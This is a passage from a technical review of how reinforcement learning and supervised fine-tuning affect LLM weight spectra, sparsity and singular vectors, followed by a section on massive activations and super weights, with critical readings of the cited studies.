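1. **The KL anchor limits the step.** The KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, in this case the model's outputs before and after a step. Reinforcement learning reweights answers that the model already produces, so each step changes this distribution only slightly. If the divergence is at most K, and the outputs respond to weight changes along the update with a sensitivity of at least μ, then the length of the step is at most about √(2K/μ).
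2. **The geometry of the pretrained model directs the step.** Some directions in weight space affect the outputs strongly and others weakly. The account holds that a step with a small KL budget goes mostly into the weak directions, away from W's leading singular directions. The spectrum then stays nearly the same.
3. **Rounding hides the smallest changes.** Where training makes only tiny changes, the bfloat16 values stay the same, and the update looks sparse.

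The paper's theorems bound the size of a single step, then use the inequalities of Weyl, Mirsky and Wedin to show that a small step has a small effect on the spectrum. They don't prove that the step avoids the leading directions, so they don't fully support the claim in the paper's subtitle that this kind of training "provably learns off the principals". The first two gates are also in tension, because the limit √(2K/μ) is tight only when the sensitivity μ is high, while the geometry gate sends updates towards directions where μ is low. In those directions, a model could move a long way with little effect on its outputs.

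Experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that a model can stay close to its starting point in behaviour without staying equally close in its weights. In a small image classifier, the KL divergence from the starting model on the new task predicted how much the model forgot about an earlier task, with an R² of 0.96. The spectral norm of the weight change predicted forgetting much less well, with an R² of 0.58, and models sometimes forgot nothing despite large weight changes.

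### Which weights change, and the rotation experiment

To test the geometry gate, Zhu and colleagues identified what they call principal weights, which are the positions of the largest entries in the part of W that comes from its k largest singular values. The weights that changed during reinforcement learning overlapped with these positions less than would be expected by chance, and with the positions of W's smallest weights more than would be expected by chance.

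Rounding alone could produce much of this pattern, because a larger weight needs a larger update before its stored value changes. When Zhu and colleagues removed the small weights from the principal set, the overlap fell further. They take this as support for their account, but rounding would also produce this drop, since the weights left in the set are the larger ones.

A training experiment avoids part of this problem by choosing the trainable weights in advance. The starting model was again DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and the scores are averages over four mathematics tests after 500 steps.

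| Weights that can change | Share of weights | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 58.6 |
| Non-principal or small weights | 74% | 58.4 |
| Random selection of the same size | 74% | 56.9 |
| Non-principal weights | 50% | 56.9 |
| Principal weights | 50% | 55.4 |

The ordering fits the account, but the differences are modest, and training on principal weights alone still worked fairly well. Rounding may also have slowed that run, because the model computes in bfloat16, where larger weights must change more before their rounded values change.

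The rotation experiment is Zhu and colleagues' most direct test of where the bias comes from. Within an attention head, the value matrix produces vectors that the output matrix then transforms. Rotating these vectors and adjusting the output matrix to cancel the rotation leaves the model's outputs exactly the same. Zhu and colleagues applied such rotations in two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base and also reordered the attention heads in one of those layers. They then trained the modified model and checked which weights changed.

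The overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance in the modified layers but stayed high in all the others. This shows that the locations of the changes depend on how the pretrained model represents its computation in individual weights, and not only on the training data or the layer's role in the network, since neither had changed.

The result doesn't establish that the cause is the sensitivity of different directions, though. Rotation also changes which weights are small. If it turns the pair (0.1, 0.001) by 45°, the pair becomes about (0.071, 0.070) in absolute value, and the small weight that was easy to change has disappeared. An explanation based only on weight size and rounding would therefore also predict a loss of overlap. Reordering the heads moves their weights to new positions, so it would reduce the overlap under almost any explanation. (The rotations leave all singular values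 of the value and output matrices unchanged, so an inspector who looks only at their spectra couldn't detect them.)

On balance, the sparsity is mostly an effect of the storage format, because it disappears in float32 while performance stays the same. But the format can't be the whole explanation. Zhu and colleagues note that their training software keeps the optimiser's internal values in float32, so consistent small changes could build up. Some weights must therefore receive more consistent updates than others, or need smaller updates before a change is visible. The overlap between runs shows that the pattern of changed weights is stable for a given starting model. It is still unclear how much of that pattern comes from weight size and how much from the geometry that Zhu and colleagues describe. Comparing changes in the float32 copies among weights of similar size could separate the two.

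### Measurements of the spectrum

Zhu and colleagues also measured the spectrum directly, with a normalised spectral shift:

NSS = √( Σ (σ_i(W + Δ) − σ_i(W))² ) / √( Σ σ_i(W)² ).

Mirsky's inequality implies that NSS can't exceed the relative size of the update. Principal angles were also measured between the spaces spanned by the leading singular vectors before and after training. An angle of 0° means the two spaces share a direction.

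In models derived from Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model, the leading singular values were nearly identical to the original ones after reinforcement learning, and the angles were small. Supervised tuning changed the singular values substantially more and produced substantially larger angles. Checkpoints from DPO, SimPO (a related preference method) and reinforcement learning on web search, software and planning tasks also had stable spectra.

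The comparison on Qwen3-14B is the most informative because both models started from the same base and had similar mathematics scores, but their updates may still have differed in size. Miahi and Belilovsky note that reinforcement learning typically uses lower learning rates than supervised fine-tuning, which would by itself make the spectral shift smaller. Zhu and colleagues describe supervised fine-tuning as distorting the spectrum, but this is relative to reinforcement learning. Biderman and colleagues, and Borodin and colleagues, found nearly unchanged spectra after full fine-tuning without reinforcement learning.

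The effect of direction can be separated from that of size. For a small update, each singular value changes by approximately

σ_i(W + Δ) − σ_i(W) ≈ u_iᵀ Δ v_i,

where v_i and u_i are the i-th input and output directions of W. An update to an n × n matrix has n² components when written in these directions, and only the n components that pair each input direction with its own output direction appear in the formula. The others mainly rotate the singular vectors.

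A random update that spreads its strength evenly over all n² components has an NSS of about 1/√n times its relative size. For n = 4096, a relative size of 0.1% gives an NSS of about 0.0016%. Multiplying W by 1.001 gives an update of the same relative size, but its NSS is 0.1%. The ratio of NSS to relative size therefore measures how strongly an update changes the spectrum for its size. Comparing this ratio between reinforcement learning and supervised tuning would test the geometry gate better than comparing NSS alone.

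Because the spectrum is stable, traces of pretraining in it should survive reinforcement learning of the kind these studies examined. For the same reason, an inspector can learn little from the spectrum about how much reinforcement learning took place, even if it used a lot of compute.

### What protects the spectrum

Sparsity can't be the main reason that reinforcement learning changes a matrix's spectrum so little. Rounding a finished matrix to bfloat16 changes each weight by at most 1/256 of its value, so the relative size of the total change is at most 0.4%. By Mirsky's inequality, the NSS between the rounded and unrounded matrices is also at most 0.4%, and it should be far smaller in practice because rounding errors are nearly random. The float32 matrix therefore has nearly the same spectrum as the bfloat16 matrix, even though training changed almost every weight in float32 and many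 weights are unchanged in bfloat16.

Zhu and colleagues also found a very stable leading spectrum after the long training of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, even though that training changed more than 60% of the stored weights.

Whether the updates preserve the model's global statistics depends on their size and on how they line up across steps and across the matrix. The following table illustrates this with the untrained random matrix from earlier, whose entries have a standard deviation of 0.02 and whose spectral norm is 2.56.

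| Updates to each weight | Typical total change per weight | Relative size of Δ | Spectral norm of Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 of 10⁻⁶, random sign at each step | 0.00003 | 0.16% | 0.004 |
| 1,000 of 10⁻⁶, each weight keeps its own random sign | 0.001 | 5% | 0.13 |
| 1,000 of 10⁻⁶, all weights have the same sign | 0.001 | 5% | 4.1 |
| 10,000 of 5 × 10⁻⁶, random sign at each step | 0.0005 | 2.5% | 0.064 |

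When all signs agree, the individual changes are as small as in the row above, but they combine into a single direction stronger than any in the original matrix. A low learning rate therefore doesn't guarantee a stable spectrum. Zhu and colleagues measured stable spectra, which implies that real updates mostly cancel over time, or spread over many directions that have little effect on the singular values, or both.

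### Longer training and higher learning rates

Longer training would weaken this protection. The size of Δ grows in proportion to the number of steps if the updates keep pointing the same way, but only with the square root of that number if their signs are random. In both cases, the size is also proportional to the learning rate.

Training stability limits the learning rate. In Miahi and Belilovsky's GRPO runs, rates above about 5 × 10⁻⁶ made training unstable. The limit probably varies with the model and the algorithm. It also applies to each step, so the total change can still grow with the length of the run.

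There may also be a limit on how strongly reinforcement learning can change the leading directions without damaging the model. Zhu and colleagues trained two small models with PiSSA, the LoRA variant that starts from the top singular vectors of W. PiSSA runs often collapsed earlier than ordinary LoRA runs at the higher learning rates and had no clear advantage at lower ones. The runs lasted only 200 steps, so they don't rule out slower changes to the same directions.

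Sparsity is a poor guide to how much of the protection is left, because a weight that has already changed can keep moving without affecting the share of unchanged weights. The total size of the update can therefore keep growing after sparsity levels off. In one PRIME run, the share of unchanged weights fell during training and levelled off at around 80%, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero still had 86% unchanged after more than 20 times as many steps. The longest training run for which Zhu and colleagues report a stable spectrum lasted a little over 3,000 steps, on a model with 1.5 billion weights. For much longer runs, an inspector would need to know the relative size of the update, or at least the learning rate and the number of steps, before assuming that the spectrum still reflects pretraining.

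## Instruction-tuned and distilled checkpoints compared with their base models

Supervised fine-tuning can change the overall scale of a spectrum while hardly changing its shape. In two released instruction-tuned models, nearly all the singular values are about 10% smaller than in the base model, in every type of matrix. This makes the norms clearly smaller but leaves the tail exponent almost unchanged.

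### Singular values after and before tuning

*Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (He and Cao, 2026) compared four base models with the developer's instruction-tuned version of each and with a "distilled" reasoning version, which DeepSeek made by training the base model on long worked solutions from a larger model. For each weight matrix, He and Cao divided the i-th largest singular value after tuning by the i-th largest before it, then averaged this ratio over the largest 90% of the singular values in all layers. The ratio fluctuates more for the smallest 10%, probably because the same absolute shift is a larger fraction of a small value.

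The last two rows compare two base models with each other instead.

| Base model | Compared with | Query, key and value | Attention output | MLP | Largest standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Instruct version | 0.903–0.908 | 0.904 | 0.902 | 0.005 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek distilled version | 0.951–0.972 | 1.355 | 0.969–0.972 | 0.013 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Instruct version | 0.904–0.910 | 0.906 | 0.902 | 0.011 |
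| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepSeek distilled version | 0.974–0.984 | 1.380 | 0.984–0.985 | 0.007 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruct version | 0.995–0.996 | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.003 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek distilled version | 0.990–1.004 | 1.411 | 0.999–1.004 | 0.019 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Instruct version | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.002 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek distilled version | 0.986–0.994 | 1.395 | 0.991–0.992 | 0.014 |
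| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.647–0.702 | 0.629 | 0.697–0.728 | 0.173 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.639–0.703 | 0.626 | 0.650–0.679 | 0.083 |

Any small update keeps all the singular value ratios close to 1, so the figures for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct mainly show that the updates changed the singular values very little. The near-uniform ratio, which He and Cao describe as a general regularity of fine-tuning, is surprising only where it is far from 1, as in the two Qwen2.5-Math instruct models and the attention output matrices of the distilled models.

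The two base models in each of the last two rows also share some of their training, though He and Cao treat them as models with different pretraining data. The Qwen2.5-Math models started from Qwen2.5 base models and then trained on more than a trillion tokens of mathematical text, according to *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Read from Qwen2.5 to Qwen2.5-Math, the ratios mean that this further training raised the singular values by very roughly 40% to 60%, and quite unevenly. Borodin and colleagues saw almost no change in the spectrum after 10 to 50 billion further tokens, so the length of continued pretraining may matter a great deal. These rows don't show how much two models with no shared training would differ.

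### Do the remaining differences matter?

To test whether a single factor describes the change in singular values well enough, He and Cao kept each tuned matrix's singular vectors but replaced its singular values with those of the base model multiplied by a rounded factor, such as 0.9 for the Qwen2.5-Math instruct models. The four instruct models' scores changed by at most 0.5 percentage points on GSM8K and by less than 5 points on three other tests. So the small departures from uniform scaling contribute little to what these models learned.

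The distilled models gained 7 to 10 points on GSM8K after the same replacement. He and Cao suggest that the replacement removes noise from the singular values. The gains may also come from their 1,024-token limit on answers, which cuts off many long solutions. The three Qwen-based models gave shorter answers on average after the replacement, so more answers could finish within the limit. The Llama-based model's answers became slightly longer, though, so the limit can't explain all the gains.

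As a control, they inserted the singular values of Qwen2.5-1.5B into the tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and accuracy dropped to zero. They take this as evidence that the shape of the original spectrum is essential. But the inserted values were also about a third smaller on average, and they did not correct for that, so the models may have failed because of the scale, the shape or both.

Rescaling is only part of the update. The singular vectors rotate too, and He and Cao found that the input and output directions of each matrix rotate almost identically. They present this as a second regularity of fine-tuning, but nearly any small update would cause it. Write m_ij = u_iᵀΔv_j for the component of the update that connects the j-th input direction of W to the i-th output direction. To first order, the angle by which directions i and j mix has two parts:

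- a part that is the same for inputs and outputs, of size |m_ij + m_ji| / (2|σ_i − σ_j|)
- a part that is opposite for inputs and outputs, of size |m_ij − m_ji| / (2(σ_i + σ_j)).

Directions with neighbouring singular values mix the most. For them, the first denominator (the difference between the two values) is far smaller than the second (their sum). Around the 100th singular value of the idealised power-law matrix, the difference is about 0.007 and the sum is about 5.4, so the shared part is typically more than 700 times as large as the other part.

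### Effects of a change of scale on the statistics

If an update multiplies every singular value by 0.90, the idealised matrix changes as follows:

| Statistic | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm | 93.6 | 84.2 |
| Spectral norm | 9.47 | 8.52 |
| Median singular value | 1.206 | 1.085 |
| Share of singular values above 1.206 | 50% | 34% |
| Stable rank | 98 | 98 |
| Tail exponent α | 2.85 | 2.85 |

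The norms were already a poor gauge of the training budget, and fine-tuning makes them even harder to interpret because it changes them by an unknown factor. Someone with only the finished weights cannot tell whether fine-tuning shrank a matrix by 10% or pretraining left it 10% smaller.

A small adapter can't lower every singular value of W by 10%. Multiplying W by 0.90 does this, but that update has the same rank as W. By interlacing, an update of lower rank r can do it only if σ_{i+r} is at most 0.9σ_i for every i up to n − r. This requires a rank of at least 1,323 in the idealised matrix and about 270 in the untrained random matrix, so a rank-16 adapter falls far short in both cases.

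Many full-rank updates would also be too small to lower all of a weight matrix's singular values by 10%. By Mirsky's inequality, that takes an update whose norm is at least 10% of the matrix's norm.

### Weight decay as a possible cause

Many training recipes include weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, in addition to the change that comes from the gradient. In the common AdamW optimiser, a step multiplies each weight by (1 − ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay setting. After T steps at a constant rate, the factor from decay alone is

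(1 − ηλ)^T ≈ exp(−ηλT).

ηλT has to be about 0.105 to reach a factor of 0.90. The table gives the number of steps for several factors at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and a weight decay of 0.1.

| Factor | Product of rate, decay and steps | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| 0.996 | 0.004 | 4,000 |
| 0.97 | 0.030 | 30,000 |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 105,000 |

Short fine-tuning runs are far from the last row. For example, He and Cao trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 1,000 reasoning examples for five passes with a batch size of 16, which is about 310 steps. At their learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, a decay of 0.1 would shrink the weights by only 0.06%.

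The recipe for the Qwen2.5-Math instruct models comes much closer. Yang and colleagues trained the 1.5B and 7B models for three passes with a batch size of 128. The learning rate fell from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 7 × 10⁻⁷, so it averaged about 10⁻⁵ if it fell steadily. The 2.5 million worked solutions alone would take about 59,000 steps. Adding one example for each of the roughly 470,000 problems used to train the model to use a Python interpreter would bring the total to about 70,000.

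With a decay of 0.1, these numbers give a factor of 0.93 to 0.94. Reaching 0.90 would take a decay of about 0.15 to 0.17, or more steps. The report's supervised recipe doesn't mention a decay setting. If the team packed several short solutions into each 4,096-token sequence, training would also have taken fewer steps. The later reinforcement learning stage could have added some shrinkage.

The pattern across matrices is stronger evidence for weight decay than the step count is. Decay alone multiplies every matrix by the same factor, regardless of its type or the size of the model. Yang and colleagues used the same supervised settings for both models, and the MLP matrices of both have a factor of 0.902. The factors for the query and key matrices are slightly higher and vary more between layers, possibly because of the gradients.

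Weight decay is therefore a plausible explanation, but nobody has confirmed it. The embedding table of the 7B model could provide a test. Rows for tokens that never occur in the fine-tuning data receive no gradient if the input table is separate from the output layer, so decay is the only thing that would change them. If decay caused the shrinkage and the developers applied it to embeddings, those rows should be shorter by one common factor close to 0.90. (Some recipes exempt embeddings, so unchanged rows wouldn't rule decay out.)

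Decay cannot have this effect in LoRA training, where W is frozen and decay shrinks only the adapter. When W is trained, one step of decay at these settings is roughly a thousandth of the smallest change that bfloat16 can represent, so the shrinkage builds up only in a float32 copy of the weights.

He and Cao explain the scaling by its effect on attention. Attention scores are products of queries and keys, so factors of 0.907 and 0.908 reduce the scores to about 82% of their former size. This spreads attention more evenly over the tokens, as a higher temperature would. The calculation shows what the smaller matrices do but not why training shrank them, and if weight decay is the cause, the more even attention is a side effect.

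### The attention output matrix in the distilled models

In all four distilled models, the singular values of the attention output matrix grew by 36% to 41%, while those of nearly all other matrices shrank slightly or stayed the same. Weight decay can't explain this growth, which is the largest in the data. The instruct versions have no similar increase.

In *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?*, Shao and Wu (2025) independently found the same anomaly. They measured the Frobenius norm of the update for each type of matrix in several distilled models. In the 14B and 32B models, the output matrix changed at least twice as much as any other type. In the 1.5B model, its change was the largest within the attention layers and the second largest overall. The anomaly is therefore not an artefact of He and Cao's calculation, and it also occurs in a 32B model they didn't examine. But both teams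 studied the same family of released models, so this is not evidence that reasoning training in general has this effect.

Shao and Wu suggest that reasoning ability lies mainly in the output matrix. When they moved the output matrices of the distilled 1.5B model into its base model, with no further training, accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 6.7% to 20%, compared with 23.3% for the distilled model. The competition has only 30 problems, so the gain is four more correct answers. In a 7B model, the same swap made answers longer without a notable gain on hard problems. Shao and Wu attribute this to mismatched normalisation layers, which rescale the hidden values between the other layers.

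They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning examples while updating only some of its parts:

| Parts trained | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7% | 83.6% | 48.5% |
| Embeddings and output head | 20.0% | 75.6% | 44.4% |
| The same, plus attention output matrices | 36.7% | 89.0% | 52.0% |
| The same, plus all attention matrices | 30.0% | 88.6% | 52.5% |
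| All | 36.7% | 90.6% | 59.1% |

Training the output matrices alone produced most of the gain. No run froze them and trained a similar number of weights elsewhere, so the experiment doesn't show that training the output matrices works better than training other weights. It also doesn't explain why the output matrices' singular values would grow by 40%.

He and Cao propose that the larger output matrix makes the model more confident in a few tokens, which could make it less likely to end its answer and so lead to longer reasoning. Their measurements give this limited support. When they removed the anomaly by restoring the base model's singular values, the attention patterns hardly changed in the Qwen-based models but became more even in the Llama-based model. They didn't test whether restoring the singular values alone shortened the answers.

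The output matrix grew by a factor of 1.415 to 1.424 relative to the value matrix of the same model, close to √2 (1.414), in models of four sizes from two families. This near-constant factor could come from a scaling step in DeepSeek's training or conversion software, or it could be a coincidence. A deliberate rescaling that preserves the model's function would not explain it, because the value matrix would have had to shrink by about 30% to compensate, and it shrank by at most 5%.

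Shao and Wu plotted the relative change of individual weights and found two peaks for the output matrix and one for every other type. Multiplying all weights by 1.4 would give a single peak at +0.4, so a uniform factor doesn't fully explain their results either. The cause of the anomaly is unknown.

### Why other studies report distorted spectra

He and Cao conclude that supervised tuning preserves the singular-value distribution, while Zhu and colleagues conclude in *The Path Not Taken* that it distorts the spectrum. Much of this disagreement may come from how they measure change. Zhu and colleagues use the normalised spectral shift (NSS), which counts any change in the singular values, so multiplying every singular value by 0.90 gives an NSS of 0.10. He and Cao measure how much the ratios between the tuned and base models' singular values vary around their average, and uniform scaling produces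 no such variation.

NSS splits exactly into the two kinds of change. If c is the single factor that best fits the new singular values, then

NSS² = (c − 1)² + s²,

where s is the root of the summed squared differences between the new singular values and c times the old ones, divided by the Frobenius norm of W. The first term measures the change of scale and the second the change of shape. He and Cao's averages give a rough idea of both. For the query matrices of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, the scale part is about 0.093 and the shape part about 0.005, so scale accounts for more than 99% of NSS². In the distilled Llama model, the query matrices have an average ratio of 1.004 and a standard deviation of 0.018, so most of their small change is not a common change of scale.

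Both methods have been applied to one model pair, with consistent results. *ISO* (Zhu, Cong and colleagues, 2026) examined the step from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to its distilled version. The shift in singular values was about 32% as large as the whole update, compared with about 2% for a later reinforcement learning stage. *ISO* also reports the ratio between the part of the update's squared norm that changes the singular values and the amount expected from a random update. After supervised training, the average ratio ranged from 89 to 1,364 across matrix types. A pure change of scale would give 1,536 for this model's query matrices, the highest possible value. The large spectral change in *ISO* is therefore expected given He and Cao's factors of 0.95 to 0.97 and 1.36.

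For reinforcement learning, the same multiple was between 1.02 and 1.35. An update in a random direction would give 1, so there is little sign that reinforcement learning specifically avoids changing the singular values. The two stages started from different weights, so comparing them isn't a controlled test of the two kinds of training.

The supervised models in *The Path Not Taken* come from the Qwen3 family. Nobody has published a split of their spectral changes into scale and shape, so their spectra may have changed in shape as well as scale. Scale can't explain the larger rotations that Zhu and colleagues measured after supervised tuning, because multiplying a matrix by a constant doesn't change its singular vectors. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) also reports consistently small rotations after reinforcement learning, so the difference in rotation does not depend on how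 one treats scale.

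## Outlier activations and the few weights behind them

A model's most extreme activations depend on very few weights, so an update that is low-rank, sparse and small can change them drastically, but doing so usually breaks the model.

### Massive activations and outlier features

Activations are the numbers a model computes as it reads a text, whereas its weights are the same for every text. Each token has a hidden state, a list of several thousand activations, one per channel. Every layer adds its output to this list and passes the sum on.

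Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a few of these activations are far larger than the rest. In one hidden state of Llama-2-7B, the four largest had magnitudes of 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, while the median was 0.2. They count an activation as massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. In Llama-2-7B, massive activations appeared only in channels 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. In Llama-2-13B, they appeared only in channels 2100 and 4743, at the first token.

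An outlier feature is a whole channel with fairly large values at many tokens. Sun and colleagues, using a criterion from Dettmers and colleagues (2022), count a channel as an outlier feature if its magnitude exceeds 6 in more than 25% of layers and at more than 6% of tokens, in more than 90 of 100 texts. Llama-2-7B had 10 outlier features and Llama-2-13B had 25, and none of these channels had massive activations. The two kinds of outlier also seem to have different causes. Raman, Sharma and Zhang (2025), in *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models*, trace channel-wide outliers to the normalisation layers, which multiply each channel by a trained factor.

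The fixed threshold of 100 doesn't suit small models. In the smallest Pythia model, with 14 million weights, the largest activation is only 83 times the median, although it stands out just as clearly. Studies of small models therefore usually track the ratio of the largest activation to the median, with no cutoff.

### From a few weights to a massive activation

Massive activations usually start in an early MLP layer. In a Llama-style model, this layer takes the normalised hidden state x and computes

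z = σ(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x), output = W_down z,

where σ is a fixed nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. A massive activation then develops as follows:

1. At the first token, a few rows of W_gate and W_up give unusually large results, and multiplying these results makes a few entries of z extremely large. Oh, Shin and Oh (2024), in *House of Cards*, call these rows massive weights.
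2. W_down turns z into the layer's output. A single entry of W_down can connect a huge entry of z to one output channel. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, call such an entry a super weight.
3. The layer adds its output to the hidden state, and the following layers carry the huge value along almost unchanged.
4. The last layers cancel it. In Llama-2-13B, Raman and colleagues measured −1,211 in channel 4743 near the start of the model, and values of +415 and +824 in the same channel from the last two layers.

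Apple's *The Super Weight*, a summary of the work by Yu and colleagues, lists the positions of these weights. The super weight is in row 2533 of W_down in Llama-2-7B and row 4743 in Llama-2-13B. Each row produces the output channel with the same number, and Sun and colleagues found massive activations in both channels.

Other models build up the activation over several layers. OLMo-7B has four super weights in layers 1, 2, 7 and 24, all in row 269. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel MLPs, called experts. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) found that one expert in each of three successive early layers gradually amplifies the activation.

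### How attention uses a constant token

A massive activation makes a token's input to later layers nearly the same in every text. Before each attention layer, a Llama model divides the hidden state by its root-mean-square size. Sun and colleagues report two massive activations in Llama-2-13B, with magnitudes of 1,264 and 781, in a hidden state of 5,120 values. These make the root-mean-square size about 21, so division reduces their magnitudes to about 61 and 38 and the median magnitude to about 0.02. The result therefore depends almost entirely on the two massive activations, which hardly vary between texts. Over 100 texts, the larger one averaged −1,277.5 with a standard deviation of 14.6.

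An attention head compares a query from the current token with keys from the tokens so far, then averages those tokens' value vectors with weights that add up to 1, even when no token is relevant. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) describes how tokens with massive activations can receive this unneeded weight because their keys and values differ drastically from those of other tokens. In Llama-2-7B, these tokens get most of the attention starting in the layer after the massive activations first appear. Their value vectors are almost constant, so each head adds a nearly constant vector to its output, which acts as a bias.

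Sun and colleagues tested this explanation by training models with extra keys and values that could serve as explicit biases. Those models did not develop massive activations.

### Removing the activation or its weights

Sun and colleagues also changed the massive activations of trained models at the layer where they first appear. Setting these activations to zero made the models fail, while setting the same number of typical activations to zero did no harm. Replacing the massive activations with their averages over many texts changed accuracy by at most 0.02 percentage points. The models therefore depend on these values being large, but hardly on how they vary between texts.

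The next table combines these results with two studies that set weights to zero instead. Oh and colleagues removed the five strongest massive weights in Llama-3-8B, which are five rows in each of two matrices, or 40,960 of the model's 8 billion weights. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* removed the super weights at the positions Yu and colleagues had published. Perplexity, measured here on Wikipedia text, is lower when a model predicts text better. Accuracy in the first five rows is averaged over five tests on which guessing would score about 40%. The last two rows use a single test on which guessing would score about 25%.

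| Model | Set to zero | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 4 activations | 5.47 | infinite | 69.0% | 36.8% |
| Llama-2-13B | 2 activations | 4.88 | 5,729 | 71.9% | 37.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5 rows in each of two matrices | 5.75 | 105 | 73.0% | 39.4% |
| Llama-3-70B | 5 rows in each of two matrices | 2.68 | 11,136 | 80.1% | 38.9% |
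| Llama-3.1-405B | 5 rows in each of two matrices | 1.41 | 1,786 | 81.3% | 38.1% |
| OLMo-1B | 2 weights | 13.09 | 47,951 | 60.6% | 27.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 weight | 8.08 | infinite | 80.3% | 25.6% |

Oh and colleagues also tried the reverse, keeping only the five rows and setting the rest of the two matrices to zero. Llama-3-8B still scored 71.0%. They conclude that pretraining concentrates on the massive weights. That conclusion is too strong, because the experiment changed the MLP in only one of 32 layers, and the model can apparently do without most of what that MLP computes as long as the MLP still produces the massive activation.

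Models differ in how much they depend on outlier activations and the weights behind them. Mixtral-8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model, kept working when Oh and colleagues removed five rows, and its accuracy fell considerably only when they removed 50. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (Su, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested models that combine ordinary attention with a linear form that takes less compute. Deleting the four largest activations before each ordinary attention layer reduced accuracy by 22% to 64% relative to the unmodified models.

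Raman and colleagues' results are hard to reconcile with the table. When they set the massive entries of z to zero, the perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B rose only from 6.9 to 7.1, but when they removed the massive values one step later, after W_down, it rose above 21,000. Oh and colleagues' removal of massive weights also sets entries of z to zero, so it should have a similar effect to the first intervention, but it raised the perplexity of the closely related Llama-3-8B to 105. Part of the discrepancy may arise because Raman and colleagues removed only entries above the massive-activation threshold, while Oh and colleagues removed five at every token. But Raman and colleagues also report that their first intervention eliminated the massive activations downstream, which should have been as harmful as removing them directly. The experiments on single weights support Oh and colleagues' result, so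 the evidence favours a strong dependence, at least in Llama-type models.

A large weight isn't necessarily critical. According to Apple, removing thousands of other outlier weights from Llama-7B, including some larger than the super weight, reduced quality only marginally. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* set the two largest weights to zero in five further models, including Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, and measured no effect. The paper presents this as evidence that not all language models have super weights, but it chose the weights by size rather than by the activations they produce, so these models could still have super weights elsewhere. The result does show that the size of the largest weight is poor evidence for an inspector, since a developer may be able to change it without harming the model.

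### Positions in fine-tuned versions

Available comparisons suggest that massive activations stay in place during fine-tuning, but few of these comparisons check the exact channels. Sun and colleagues found massive activations at the same kinds of token in Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat. Llama-3-8B-Instruct also has massive weights, and when Oh and colleagues removed them, the model could only repeat the user's prompt. Su and colleagues found massive activations at closely matching layers in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Kimi Linear, a hybrid model, but the magnitudes differed.

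The published positions are another hint of persistence. The super weight of Mistral-7B is in row 2070, and one of the two channels with massive activations in Mixtral-8x7B, from the same company, is also 2070. With 4,096 channels, the probability of a chance match is about 1 in 2,000. If Mixtral's training started from Mistral-7B's weights, that would explain the match, and the channel would have survived a large amount of further training.

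*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* reports that the super weights of OLMo-1B changed by only 0.03% on average under LoRA. This is weak evidence that LoRA preserves super weights, because the adapters covered only the attention matrices, while super weights are in the MLP's W_down. The same study trained an adapter on W_down in a separate run, and comparing the super weights before and after that run would better test whether LoRA changes them.

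There is even less direct evidence for reinforcement learning. Llama-2-7B-Chat is the closest case, since its tuning included reinforcement learning from human feedback, but the comparison covers only the kinds of token. The small updates that Miahi and Belilovsky measured suggest that super weights would survive. The largest weights in OLMo-1B are about 0.8, and at Miahi and Belilovsky's learning rate, a weight of that size would need more than 130,000 steps in the same direction to halve. But a massive activation also depends on thousands of ordinary-sized weights in W_gate and W_up, and small coordinated changes to those could alter it sooner.

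### Growth during pretraining

Massive activations are absent at the start of training. Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, followed them through the public checkpoints of nine Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion weights. For each layer, they fitted the ratio of the largest activation to the median with

ratio(t) = A · e^(−κx) · ln x + K, where x = τt + t₀.

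Here t is the training step, and A, κ, τ, t₀ and K are fitted separately for each layer. The curve has an average R² of 0.984 over 188 layers. In the middle layers, κ is close to zero, and the ratio was still rising logarithmically at the last step, 143,000. In the first few layers and the last one or two, the ratio peaked within about 60,000 steps and then declined.

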